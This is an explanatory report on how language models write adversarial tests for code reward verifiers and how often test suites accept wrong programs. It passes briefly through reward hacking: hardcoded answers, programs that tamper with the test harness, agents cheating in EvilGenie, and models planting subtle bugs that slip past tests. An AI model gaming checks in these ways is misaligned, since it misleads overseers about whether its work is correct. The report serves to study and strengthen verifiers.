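# Using language models to write adversarial tests for code reward verifiers

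## How a test suite becomes a reward and how it goes wrong

A code reward verifier is the program that determines whether code written by a language model during training earns a reward. It is usually a test suite, which consists of a set of inputs, an expected output for each, and a rule for comparing outputs. Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so some wrong programs pass, and training then rewards them. To catch these programs, several research groups now use language models to write additional, adversarial tests. These tests use inputs chosen to break a program instead of typical ones, including edge cases, very large inputs and inputs that target likely mistakes.

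The training method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses an automatic check in place of the second model that older methods trained to predict which answers people would prefer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, the term comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular.

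### The training loop

In a toy problem, a program receives a list of n integers and must print the positions of two different elements whose sum is as large as possible. The problem statement limits n to between 2 and 200,000 and each integer to between −1,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,000. The program has two seconds per input.

The model receives this statement and writes several programs for it, say eight. The training software runs each program on every test. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, a pipeline for generating tests, apply the usual rule: a program that passes all the tests earns 1 and any other program earns 0. Failing one test out of fifty costs as much as failing all fifty. (Some pipelines pay the fraction of tests passed instead, as Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out.)

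The learning algorithm then compares the eight programs with one another. In the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each program gets an advantage,

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the program's own reward, m the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely in future and programs with a negative one less likely.

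Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, it still gets +1.73, the same as the correct one. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If one more test had caught the wrong program, its advantage would have been −0.38 and the correct program's +2.65, so a single test can reverse the direction in which training pushes a wrong program.

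Wrong programs that pass the tests do the most harm on hard problems. If none of the eight programs is correct but one passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and is the only program on that problem that training reinforces. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is arguably the better outcome. The advantages are also zero when all eight pass. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of contest problems with regenerated tests, uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

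### Counting a suite's mistakes

A suite sorts programs into two piles, so it can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts. A false negative is a correct program that it rejects. Here is an invented suite judging 100 programs, of which 20 are correct:

| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 18 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 20 |
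| Wrong programs | 12 (false positives, FP) | 68 (true negatives, TN) | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

All the rates in the literature come out of these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also called recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 18/20 = 90% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 2/20 = 10% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 68/80 = 85% |
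| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 12/80 = 15% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 18/30 = 60% |

A low TPR mostly means that the tests are faulty, since a correct program should pass any valid test. A low TNR means that the tests lack cases that would expose some incorrect programs. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built from elite programming contests, interprets the two rates this way, as do Wang and colleagues.

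Precision is the share of rewards that go to correct programs, so it is the metric closest to the signal a model receives in training. It is also the easiest to misread, because it depends on which model wrote the programs. If the suite above, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 85%, grades 100 programs from a weaker model that gets only 5 right, it will accept on average 4.5 correct programs and 14.25 wrong ones. Precision drops from 60% to 24%, even though the tests are the same. Precision figures measured on different models, or on problems of different difficulty, are therefore not comparable.

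The term "false positive rate" also has two meanings in these papers. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the paper on DeepMind's contest-programming system, examines solutions that passed the tests and reports the share that are wrong. This is the complement of precision, 40% in the example above. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that writes contest problems and tests, uses the term for the share of wrong programs that pass, 15% in the example. This report uses the second meaning from here on.

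Any such rate applies only to the programs it was measured on. *AetherCode* reports a TPR and a TNR of 100% on its own collection of solutions, but experts wrote tests specifically to fail the wrong solutions in that collection, so a new wrong program could still pass.

### Four kinds of undeserved pass

Programs can earn a reward they do not deserve in quite different ways, and extra tests do not help equally against all of them.

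The simplest case is a genuine attempt at the problem that contains a bug. For the toy problem, a model might write a program that scans the list once, keeping the two largest values so far, and starts both at zero. This works whenever at least two of the numbers are positive, but if all of them are negative, the program never records a position. Random tests rarely catch this bug. A list of ten numbers drawn evenly from the allowed range has fewer than two positive ones about once in a hundred tries, and a list of a hundred almost never does. Larger random tests would therefore slow the suite down without catching the bug more often, while one short list of negative numbers would expose it. Extra tests work well here, provided that somebody thinks of the right input.

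A slow positive is a program whose outputs are correct but which takes too long, and which passes because the tests are small. A program that compares every pair of elements solves the toy problem correctly. At n = 1,000 it makes about 500,000 comparisons and finishes at once, but at n = 200,000 it makes about 20 billion and far exceeds the two-second limit. A large input is enough to expose the fault here, but often the input also needs the right shape. He et al. give the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the path lengths from every node of a tree to the root. The naive program walks each path edge by edge. Paths in a random tree are short, growing only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so the program passes even a large random test. A chain, where each node hangs from the one before, makes the running time quadratic. Among the wrong programs that three language models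 wrote for the study, 30% failed by exceeding the time limit, against 14.9% for human submissions, so slow positives matter more for models than experience with human programmers would suggest.

Li and colleagues count slow positives separately from false positives. He and colleagues count them as wrong, as a contest judge would, because they exceed the time limit. This report follows He and colleagues unless otherwise noted.

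Special-cased programs recognise the expected test inputs instead of solving the problem. In the toy case, such a program would print "2 3" whenever the list is 3, 8, 5. To write it, the model has to know the inputs, either because the problem statement shows them as examples or because the model is an agent that can open files. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, counts a program as hardcoded if it contains the answers or reads them from the test file as it runs. Tests that the model never sees catch a pure lookup table. They are less effective when a program combines a general algorithm with special cases, which Gabor and colleagues note agents frequently do, because such a program passes many of the unseen tests too.

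The line between cheating and honest bugs is blurry. Gabor and colleagues keep a separate category for heuristic solutions, such as a program that searches exhaustively when the input is small and prints a fixed answer when it is large. An extreme version is a program that always prints "NO" to a yes-or-no question. Li and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only evaluation problems whose tests had at least two different outputs. It is hard to say whether the model "meant" to cheat in such cases. The reward doesn't depend on intent, because a test catches the program if its input lies outside the range where the shortcut works.

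Adding more tests doesn't protect against a program that interferes with the test machinery. The program might overwrite the file of expected outputs, end the process before any comparison takes place, or return an object that compares as equal to everything. Preventing this requires isolating the tests and the code that runs them from the program.

Zhang instead distinguishes engineered exploits, which leave visible traces in the code, from natural false positives, which look like honest attempts but are wrong. A filter that searches for signs of cheating can find engineered exploits, but tests are needed to show that a natural false positive is incorrect.

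### Errors that repeat

A 15% false positive rate may sound like tolerable noise. Whether it is depends on how the errors fall.

Suppose first that the verifier errs by lottery. Each time a wrong program comes up it has a 15% chance of passing, each time a correct one comes up it has a 10% chance of failing, and every draw is independent. Over many attempts a correct program earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.15. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as

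E = f + (1 − f − g) × c

where f is the false positive rate, g the false negative rate, and c is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant f, which leaves the signal scaled by 1 − f − g, here 0.75. Training gets a weaker push, but on average the push is still in the right direction.

A test suite, by contrast, gives the same program the same result every time. The program that starts its two maxima at zero will always pass a suite that has no lists of negative numbers. Its average reward is 1, not 0.15, and the gap between it and a correct program is zero, not 0.75. The 15% is an average over all wrong programs, most of which always fail while a few always pass. Repeated attempts do not average out the error of passing a wrong program, which Zhang calls "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task".

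*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) formally distinguishes random noise from systematic error. Among answers that are equally correct or incorrect, random noise does not depend on the question or the answer, whereas systematic error does, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. The error rate can therefore change during training. If the model writes more of the kinds of programs that a test suite wrongly accepts, a suite that accepted 15% of wrong programs at the start may accept far more by the end, even though nobody has changed it. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, the most extreme verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and performance collapsed.

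A persistent error does not always end that badly. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Training can easily reinforce a bug that appears in one out of ten programs, but not a trick the model never produces. Training experiments have had mixed results on how much ordinary test gaps harm the trained model.

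False negatives also repeat. If one test in the suite has a wrong expected output, every correct solution to that problem fails the test and earns no reward.

### What goes into a test

Adding good tests takes more than thinking up inputs. Four programs usually share the work.

The reference solution is a program that people trust to be correct, and it supplies the expected outputs. For the toy problem, it could be a one-pass scan that starts from the first two elements instead of zeros.

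A generator is a program that produces test inputs. One generator might print short lists of negative numbers, and another a list of 200,000 elements. A language model is asked to write the generator instead of the input itself because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it cannot write out a graph with a million vertices but can write the few lines of code that build one.

Generators make mistakes, so a validator checks each input against the problem statement. In the toy case, it confirms that n is between 2 and 200,000, that exactly n integers follow, and that each is in range. Without the validator, a one-element list could enter the suite. That list has no valid answer, and a correct program may crash on it and lose its reward.

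Finally, the checker judges the output. On the list 8, 5, 5, both "1 2" and "1 3" are right, but a plain text comparison with the reference output would reject one of them. The checker has to add up the two chosen elements and compare the total with the reference's total. It also has to confirm that the positions differ, or it would accept "1 1" on the list 5, 5. He et al. found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset needed a special judging function like this.

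Zhou and colleagues write that the validator is meant to limit false negatives and the generator to limit false positives. This is a fair rule of thumb, though Wang and colleagues point out that invalid inputs can cause both kinds of error.

### Why the evidence comes from programming contests

Most research on these methods uses competitive programming, in which contestants solve short algorithmic problems in timed contests. The problem statements specify the input format, ranges and time limit, which a validator needs. Many problems also have accepted human solutions that can serve as references. Of the problems that He and colleagues gathered from 13 platforms, 68% came with at least one. The contest platform's judge gives every submission a verdict, such as accepted, wrong answer or time limit exceeded. Ordinary software projects rarely provide all of this.

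The platforms mostly keep their tests private. Codeforces, one of the largest, does not show a test in full once it exceeds roughly 400 characters, according to Li and colleagues, and this hides the large inputs that catch slow programs. A lab also can't send each training program to the judge, which He and colleagues found far too slow to serve as a reward. *AetherCode* adds that Codeforces limits how often users may submit and forbids crawlers on its judging pages. Researchers can instead use verdicts on a fixed set of programs as the ground truth and count how often a home-made suite disagrees with them. Wang and colleagues did this with 1.72 million human submissions.

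## How many wrong programs existing test suites accept

No test suite can reject every possible wrong program when a problem has more possible inputs than the suite has tests, because someone can always write a program that answers the tested inputs correctly and gets another one wrong. Researchers therefore ask how many of the wrong programs actually written by people or models pass the suite.

Measuring how many wrong programs a suite accepts requires a pool of programs and a way to label each one right or wrong, and the result depends on both. Suppose a suite for the toy problem contains no all-negative list. Its TNR is 100% on a pool of programs that crash on every input, but 0% on a pool of programs that start both maxima at zero. The labels can come from a contest judge's verdicts, official tests published by the organisers, or experts who read the code. Verdicts and official tests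 can label hundreds of thousands of programs, but both rely on test suites, so they mislabel any wrong program whose error those suites miss. Experts can spot an error that no test triggers, but they work slowly, so their samples are small.

### AlphaCode's hand-checked estimates

In 2022, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how often wrong programs pass the tests, using expert labels. They compared their own contest dataset, CodeContests, with the existing datasets APPS (problems from programming sites) and HumanEval (164 short Python functions). From each, they drew 50 problems for which their one-billion-parameter model had written at least one program that passed all the tests, and they examined one such program per problem by hand.

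| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before changes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The drop from 62% to 4% came from two changes. The first added tests by mutating existing inputs: flipping bits in binary inputs, randomly raising or lowering integers, and swapping or changing characters in strings. A mutated input entered the suite only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it. The procedure stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem, and on 6.3% of problems it could not reach 200 because the input format was too complex. The second change dropped evaluation problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer.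 Some of the improvement therefore comes from removing badly tested problems rather than testing them better, but the table doesn't show how much.

The samples are also small. Four percent of 50 is two programs, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. The interval for the 62% rate is 48% to 74%, so the improvement is real, but the final rate could well be several times higher or lower than 4%.

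The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the dataset as a reward. If slow programs count as wrong, only 54% of the programs that pass the final version's tests are correct. This is probably because mutation starts from the available tests, and Codeforces hides the long ones. Adding one to a number in a short list gives another short list, which a slow program can still process in time.

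### Why hard problems need stricter suites

The rates in that table depend on the model as well as on the tests. If p is the share of a model's programs that are correct, a suite's precision is

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p))

If a test suite has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90, and half the programs are correct, its precision is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 0.90. If only one in twenty programs is correct, precision falls to 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.095), or about 0.33, so two out of three rewards go to wrong programs.

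| Share of programs that are correct | Precision at TPR 95%, TNR 90% | TNR needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 89.4% |
| 1 in 20 | 33% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 99.99% |

In the second row, the share of wrong programs that pass must be 19 times smaller than in the first, because there are 19 wrong programs for each correct one. A suite that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on the problems where a model has most to learn. He and colleagues report the precision of their suites separately for each difficulty level, which makes this effect visible.

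The formula also explains why the number of attempts matters in the 2022 comparison. The model had a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and 200 at each HumanEval problem. With a million attempts at a problem far beyond the model's ability, even a suite that accepts one wrong program in 100,000 will let some through, and the problem then counts as solved. Li and colleagues note that fewer attempts and easier problems both tend to lower the false positive rate, so APPS and HumanEval had an advantage, but they still had far higher rates than the final CodeContests.

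### Enlarging HumanEval and MBPP

Mechanical mutation cannot pick out interesting inputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, kept the mutation step but had a language model write the starting inputs. They gave ChatGPT the reference solution for each HumanEval task and a few existing inputs, and asked for inputs that would test difficult corner cases. Using three different prompts, they collected about 30 of these seed inputs per task.

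A program then mutated the seeds according to their data types. It changed integers by one, and in lists it removed an item, repeated one, or replaced one with a mutated version. Every valid new input went back into the pool, so later mutations could build on earlier ones. The program had an hour per task to try to generate 1,000 extra inputs. To keep out invalid inputs, the researchers added assertions to 83 of the 164 tasks, with conditions such as "n must be positive", that stop the task's code when an input violates them.

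The EvalPlus framework increased the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1 in a version named HumanEval+. It later extended MBPP, a set of crowdsourced Python exercises with three tests each, into MBPP+, which now has 35 times as many tests as the original.

One program that the new tests caught was ChatGPT's answer to a task that asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorts the elements correctly, but its last line converts them to a set, which does not preserve order. Very small integers happen to come out of a Python set in ascending order, so the answers on the original tests, such as 2, 3, 4, were correct. The numbers 6, 8 and 1 come out in the wrong order.

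The study tested 26 models. GPT-4, writing one program per task, passed the original tests on 88.4% of tasks but the extended tests on only 76.2%. Of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests, 20 were wrong, or about one in seven. The drop varied by model. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, while Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1% and overtook it. A weak suite can therefore inflate one model's score more than another's, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

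Some of the reference solutions were also wrong. Liu and colleagues rewrote all of them and found defects in 18 of the originals, 11% of the tasks. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, contained the condition "month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30". Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the program rejected the 31st of every month. None of the original tests exposed this. Anyone who used this solution to compute expected outputs for new tests would have created tests that fail correct programs.

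### Deliberate bugs as a yardstick

The studies above needed a supply of wrong programs, which is easy to find for a popular contest problem and hard to find for a new one. Mutation testing, an older idea from software engineering, makes its own. A tool takes a correct program and changes one small thing, for instance "<" to "≤". Each faulty copy is a mutant, and a test that makes the mutant fail "kills" it. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number created. (The mutation here happens to the program. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used the word for changes to inputs as well.)

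In the toy problem, the correct scan keeps the largest and second-largest values so far, starting from the first two elements. One mutant skips the last element of the list, and a test whose largest number comes last kills it. Another starts both values at zero and survives until someone adds an all-negative list. A third replaces ">" with "≥". It may print a different pair of positions when there are ties, but the sum is the same and the checker accepts it, so no valid test can kill it. Such mutants are equivalent to the original program, and no general procedure can identify them all. They lower the score without revealing a gap in the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that 5 to 20% of all mutants are equivalent.

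Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well mutants stand in for the mistakes that models make. To save computing time, they shrank the extended HumanEval suite in three ways, each time keeping just enough tests to preserve one property of the full suite. They then ran the smaller suites on programs from a model that had not been used to select the tests. The results for GPT-4's 20 wrong programs, converted into counts, are as follows.

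| Property preserved | Tests per task | Wrong GPT-4 programs caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same branches of the reference solution | 11.3 | 4 |
| Kills the same mutants | 11.4 | 9 |
| Rejects the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 16 |
| All of these | 16.1 | 17 |

Running every branch of the code was a poor guide. Mutants were a better one, and other models' real errors were much better still, presumably because models tend to make the same mistakes. The combined suite caught 17 of the 20 with about one forty-seventh of the tests, so the number of tests is a poor measure of a suite's quality.

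Most mutants generated by fixed rules are easy to kill. When Kiele and colleagues ran the standard tool mutmut on HumanEval, it produced 2,841 mutants, of which only 126 passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. They then had language models write the mutants instead. Each model was given the problem statement, the correct solution and the original tests, and had to introduce one subtle bug that those tests would miss. They used the extended tests to check whether each bug was genuine.

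The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed this at the first attempt for 144 of 164 HumanEval tasks (87.8%) and 299 of 378 MBPP tasks (79.1%). Without seeing the tests, it succeeded on 12.2% and 23.0%. The weakest, GPT-4.1 Mini, reached 31.7% on HumanEval when it could see the tests. These percentages count tasks, so they show that most tasks have a gap that a capable model can find by reading the tests. They don't measure the share of wrong programs that the original tests accept.

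A model in training normally can't read the tests, but it can find some of the same gaps by trial and error. In a further experiment, the researchers told Gemini which test had caught its bug and gave it two more attempts. Its success rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5%, even without the tests in its prompt. The feedback included the failing input and the expected output, which is much more information than a pass-or-fail reward provides, so the figure doesn't predict how often a model would succeed in training. But it shows that feedback can quickly make up for not seeing the tests.

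Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants also passed the extended tests. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and judged 49 to be real bugs, 9 to be equivalent to the original program, and 7 to exploit tasks that never define the right answer. Nobody repeated the labelling independently. One of the 49 bugs is in a task to count how often a substring occurs in a string, where the extended suite never tries an empty substring. Gemini found these gaps with a single attempt per task, even though the extended suite has 80 times as many tests as the original.

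### Counting kinds of error

A different weakness of real wrong programs is that many of them contain the same mistake. When thousands of contestants make one mistake, a suite that catches only that mistake gets a high TNR. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TC-Bench, a benchmark built to correct for this.

They start from a matrix with one row for each wrong program and one column for each official test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. An example matrix from the paper fits the toy problem if its rows and columns stand for the following:

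| | Short list, all negative | 200,000 random numbers | 200,000 negative numbers | Short list, largest value twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts both maxima at zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compares every pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compares every pair, written differently | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prints one position twice if the two largest are equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of those rows is a weighted sum of the others. Here the second and third of the four wrong programs have the same pattern of failures, so their rows are identical. The three distinct rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 3.

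A matrix has as many independent columns as independent rows, so the rank is also an upper limit on how many tests are necessary. The first, second and fourth columns are independent, and the third is the sum of the first two. A program that passes the first, second and fourth tests has zeros in those columns, so it also has a zero in the third and passes the whole suite. Those three tests therefore reject every program that the full suite rejects. Fewer may be enough, since the third and fourth tests alone reject all four programs, although they don't distinguish the first program from the second.

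For each problem, an algorithm named WrongSelect first drops wrong programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would catch them. From the rest, it chooses a number of programs equal to the rank, with as little overlap as possible between the tests they fail. Luo and colleagues ended up with 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the submissions they started from.

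Thirteen language models then wrote tests using five published methods. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with the method of He and colleagues, rejected 63% of the wrong programs. The rejection rate depends heavily on which wrong programs are in the pool. On a subset of 100 problems, tests from another method, modelled on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, rejected close to 100% of the full pool but just over 50% of the TC-Bench selection.

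Neither figure is the true one, since the rate that matters for a reward depends on how often the model in training writes each kind of wrong program. At first, that mix may resemble the full pool, in which common errors dominate. But training reinforces the wrong programs that pass, so a pattern that is rare at the start can become common, which makes the lower figure the better warning. TC-Bench also leaves out most slow programs, because it includes only submissions that the judge had marked as wrong answers (the second and third rows of the example would not have qualified). Its rows record failures on official tests, so a bug that those tests miss cannot appear in the matrix.

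### Perfect scores and new programs

*AetherCode* sets the highest standard in this literature. Its tests correctly judge all of the more than 30,000 human solutions collected for its 456 problems. To reach this score, 67 experienced competitive programmers wrote tests to catch the wrong solutions that automatically generated tests had missed. It is unclear how well the score predicts whether the tests would reject a new wrong program.

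A perfect score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a test suite accepts few wrong programs. The benchmark guarantees at least 20 wrong solutions per problem. A suite that rejects 20 wrong programs drawn at random could still accept as many as 14% of such programs, at 95% confidence. With 50 programs the limit is about 6%. By the earlier table, a problem that a model solves once in twenty attempts requires a rate below 0.6%. Both limits are too low here, because they assume that the wrong programs weren't used to build the suite. The benchmark's paper acknowledges that a perfect score may not guarantee robustness on problems with fewer than 50 wrong solutions, and reports that a team of ICPC gold medallists with problem-setting experience reviewed the tests for every problem.

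A fairer trial uses programs that the test writers had never seen. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for the official suites of AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, by looking for wrong programs among 20,375 C++ submissions that AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems. The search used five commercial and open coding agents, which are language models that can run code and work through many steps. For each problem, an agent received the statement and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs. It did not have access to the official tests or the submissions being audited.

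An accepted submission that fails a machine-written test may still be correct, because the test itself may be wrong. The researchers therefore took the expected output from eight other accepted solutions, required a validator written from the problem statement alone to approve the input, and used brute-force programs to settle disputes. The suites from one agent, Codex running GPT-5.4, flagged 729 submissions that failed in the same way each time. For 125 of these, a vote among a larger group of accepted submissions went against the eight reference solutions, and 123 of the 125 came from a single problem. Another 15 differed from the expected output only by rounding. Excluding both groups left 589 wrong submissions, 2.9% of the sample, spread over 74 of the 106 problems.

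The five agents together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4%. The researchers discarded another 1,094 candidates because they failed only on inputs that broke the rules of the problem. Without the validators, more than half of the apparent discoveries would have rested on invalid inputs. One researcher checked 203 of the confirmed cases by hand and overturned none.

The count is a minimum, because it leaves out slow programs and whatever all five agents missed. The sample consists of the first 200 accepted submissions per problem, and all the problems are of medium difficulty, so the count isn't an estimate for the whole platform. Xie and colleagues conclude that the official suites remain the stronger choice for use alone and that the agents' tests complement them rather than replace them. On submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the logic errors in the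 pool, the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs caught 82.7%. Most of the programs that the official tests appear to miss are ones they stop for running too long, which the study did not count.

An error rate of 4.4% among accepted programs is mostly harmless in a contest, but it could be much higher for a model that rarely solves the problem. The 4.4% comes from human contestants, many of whom do solve it. Suppose that half of their submissions were correct, and that the same suites graded a model that is right once in twenty attempts. If the suites accepted the model's wrong programs as often as the contestants' wrong programs, only about 53% of the model's accepted programs would be correct. This calculation is hypothetical, since a model's wrong programs may be easier or harder to catch than a contestant's.

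Like AtCoder's, the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad have gaps. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent that inspects individual submissions, and gives two that passed all of these tests but fail on valid inputs. One solves the problem efficiently but then runs an unnecessary loop, whose number of steps is the square of the size of the largest group of identical items. With 200,000 identical items, the loop takes 40 billion steps. Two cases don't show how common the fault is, but TC-Bench takes some of its problems from the same olympiad and treats the official tests as ground truth.

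Many test generators also assume that the platform's verdicts are correct. CodeContests-O, which revises its tests after seeing which programs pass them, uses these verdicts to label programs as correct or incorrect. Xie and colleagues point out that when one of its tests exposes a bug the judge missed, the system treats the test as faulty and changes it.

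## Writing hard test inputs from the problem statement

Official contest tests are mostly private, so people building a new suite usually start from the problem statement and a few accepted solutions. The simplest approach is to show a language model the statement and ask it for inputs. TACO, a dataset of about 26,000 contest problems, used this approach, which works for small inputs. But in the toy problem, a list of 200,000 integers is more than two million characters long, so large inputs need a generator.

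Many inputs also have to satisfy constraints that random numbers almost never meet. One problem that He and colleagues use as an example in their prompts gives up to 100,000 sticks, each between 1 and 1,000,000,000 long, and guarantees that they cannot form a polygon, which means the longest stick is at least as long as all the others together. If a program draws 100,000 lengths at random, the others add up to about 50,000 times the longest, so redrawing is practically certain to fail. The program can instead pick the longest stick first, pick a total for the others that is no larger, and split that total into random pieces. A model can work out this method once and put it in a generator, which can then produce as many valid inputs as needed.

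Tools that ignore the problem statement do badly. He et al. tried AFL++, a standard fuzzer that mutates inputs blindly to find crashes, on 53 programs. So many of its inputs were invalid that its tests accepted only 30% of the correct programs, compared with 87% for tests from their own pipeline.

### Four kinds of input

That pipeline, HardTestGen, gives GPT-4o the problem statement, an accepted solution and a validator. The model then produces inputs in four ways.

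| Kind | What the model writes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The inputs themselves, at most 300 characters each | 10 |
| Range-based | One function that draws a random valid input from the full ranges | 20 |
| Stratified | One function for each category of answer, such as "Yes" and "No" | 10 per category |
| Hacking | One function for each scenario in which a flawed program would fail | 10 per scenario |

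Each problem gets either range-based or stratified inputs, but not both. After filtering, the average problem has 39 tests. The model calls cost $0.23 per problem, or roughly $6,000 for the 26,600 problems in the finished dataset. Of the 32,500 problems that He and colleagues tried, 3.7% dropped out because the pipeline produced no valid input.

Direct inputs imitate the examples in the problem statement. They are good for catching plain logic errors but too short to expose slow programs.

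Range-based inputs add larger tests. For the toy problem, the function would draw n uniformly at random between 2 and 200,000, so the largest of 20 lists would have about 190,000 elements on average, enough to make the program that compares every pair run out of time. In a real example from He et al., an AtCoder problem asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, wrote a double loop that passed TACO's tests and the direct inputs but failed on the range-based ones.

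Stratified inputs are for problems whose answers fall into categories. In one such problem, the program must print the smallest number of multiplications by 2 or 3 that turn a number n into a number m, or −1 if this is impossible. It is almost always impossible for two random numbers, so a program that always prints −1 would pass a suite of random inputs. The model writes two functions to cover both cases. One starts from n and multiplies it by 2 or 3 up to 20 times to get m, which guarantees a solution. The other picks an m that is not a multiple of n.

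For hacking inputs, the model first describes several flawed programs, such as a brute-force search or a standard algorithm that ignores a corner case. It then thinks of scenarios where they would fail or time out, and writes a function for each scenario. Sometimes a single fixed input is enough. If the task is to say whether a positive number is the sum of two positive even numbers, a program that answers "Yes" for every even number fails only on the input 2. He et al. tell the model to skip this step if the hack would just be a very large input, since the range-based functions already cover that.

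Another example from their prompts shows how specific a hack may have to be. The task is to delete pairs of equal neighbouring letters from a string until none are left. An efficient program reads the string once, while a naive one scans it repeatedly, removing every pair it finds on each scan. The naive program clears a string such as "aabbccdd" in one scan, even though it is full of pairs. A string whose second half mirrors the first, such as "abcddcba", is harder because it has only one pair at a time, in the middle. If such a string has 100,000 letters and no other equal neighbours, the naive program needs 50,000 scans and reads about 2.5 billion letters.

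Hacking inputs can also catch ordinary bugs that nobody planned for. In the multiplication problem, suppose a program checks that m is a multiple of n, divides the quotient by 2 and 3 as often as possible, and counts the divisions, but never checks that the result is 1. For n = 1 and m = 5 it prints 0 instead of −1. It would pass all ten direct inputs that He and colleagues print for this problem, and both stratified functions, because their impossible cases never use a multiple of n. Only one hacking function in the suite would catch it. That function is aimed at slow recursive searches and draws n between 1 and 5 and m between 400 and 500 million. In about 46% of its draws, m is a multiple of n, and the quotient almost always has a prime factor other than 2 and 3, so ten draws would expose the bug more than 99% of the time.

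### Why size is not enough

The tree problem from the first section shows how much the shape of an input can matter. An efficient program gets each node's distance by adding one edge to its parent's distance, so it takes about 200,000 steps for n = 200,000 nodes. The naive program walks every node's path to the root edge by edge, so its number of steps depends on how deep the nodes are.

The easiest way to generate a valid random tree is to attach each new node to a random earlier one. This is a random recursive tree, and its i-th node is on average about ln i edges from the root. Adding up the expected depths of all nodes gives

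n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n − 1) ≈ 200,000 × 11.8 ≈ 2.4 million steps.

In a chain, the first node is 0 edges from the root, the second 1, and the last 199,999, which gives

n × (n − 1) / 2 ≈ 20 billion steps.

At a hundred million steps per second, the naive program takes about 0.02 seconds on the random tree and more than three minutes on the chain, though both have the same number of nodes. Adding more random trees would not help, because a random recursive tree of this size is almost never deep enough to make the program slow.

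He et al. found the same pattern in a program that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote for an AtCoder problem. Up to 100,000 squares stand in a row, each with a height, and a player who starts on any square may keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves. Qwen's program simulated the walk from every starting square. On random heights, a walk ends after fewer than two comparisons on average, so the program makes about 170,000 comparisons in total and passes. The model that wrote the tests proposed three hacking inputs: rising heights, falling heights, and heights that alternate between high and low. On falling heights, every walk continues to the end of the row, so the program needs about 5 billion comparisons, and it timed out.

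### How much each kind of test adds

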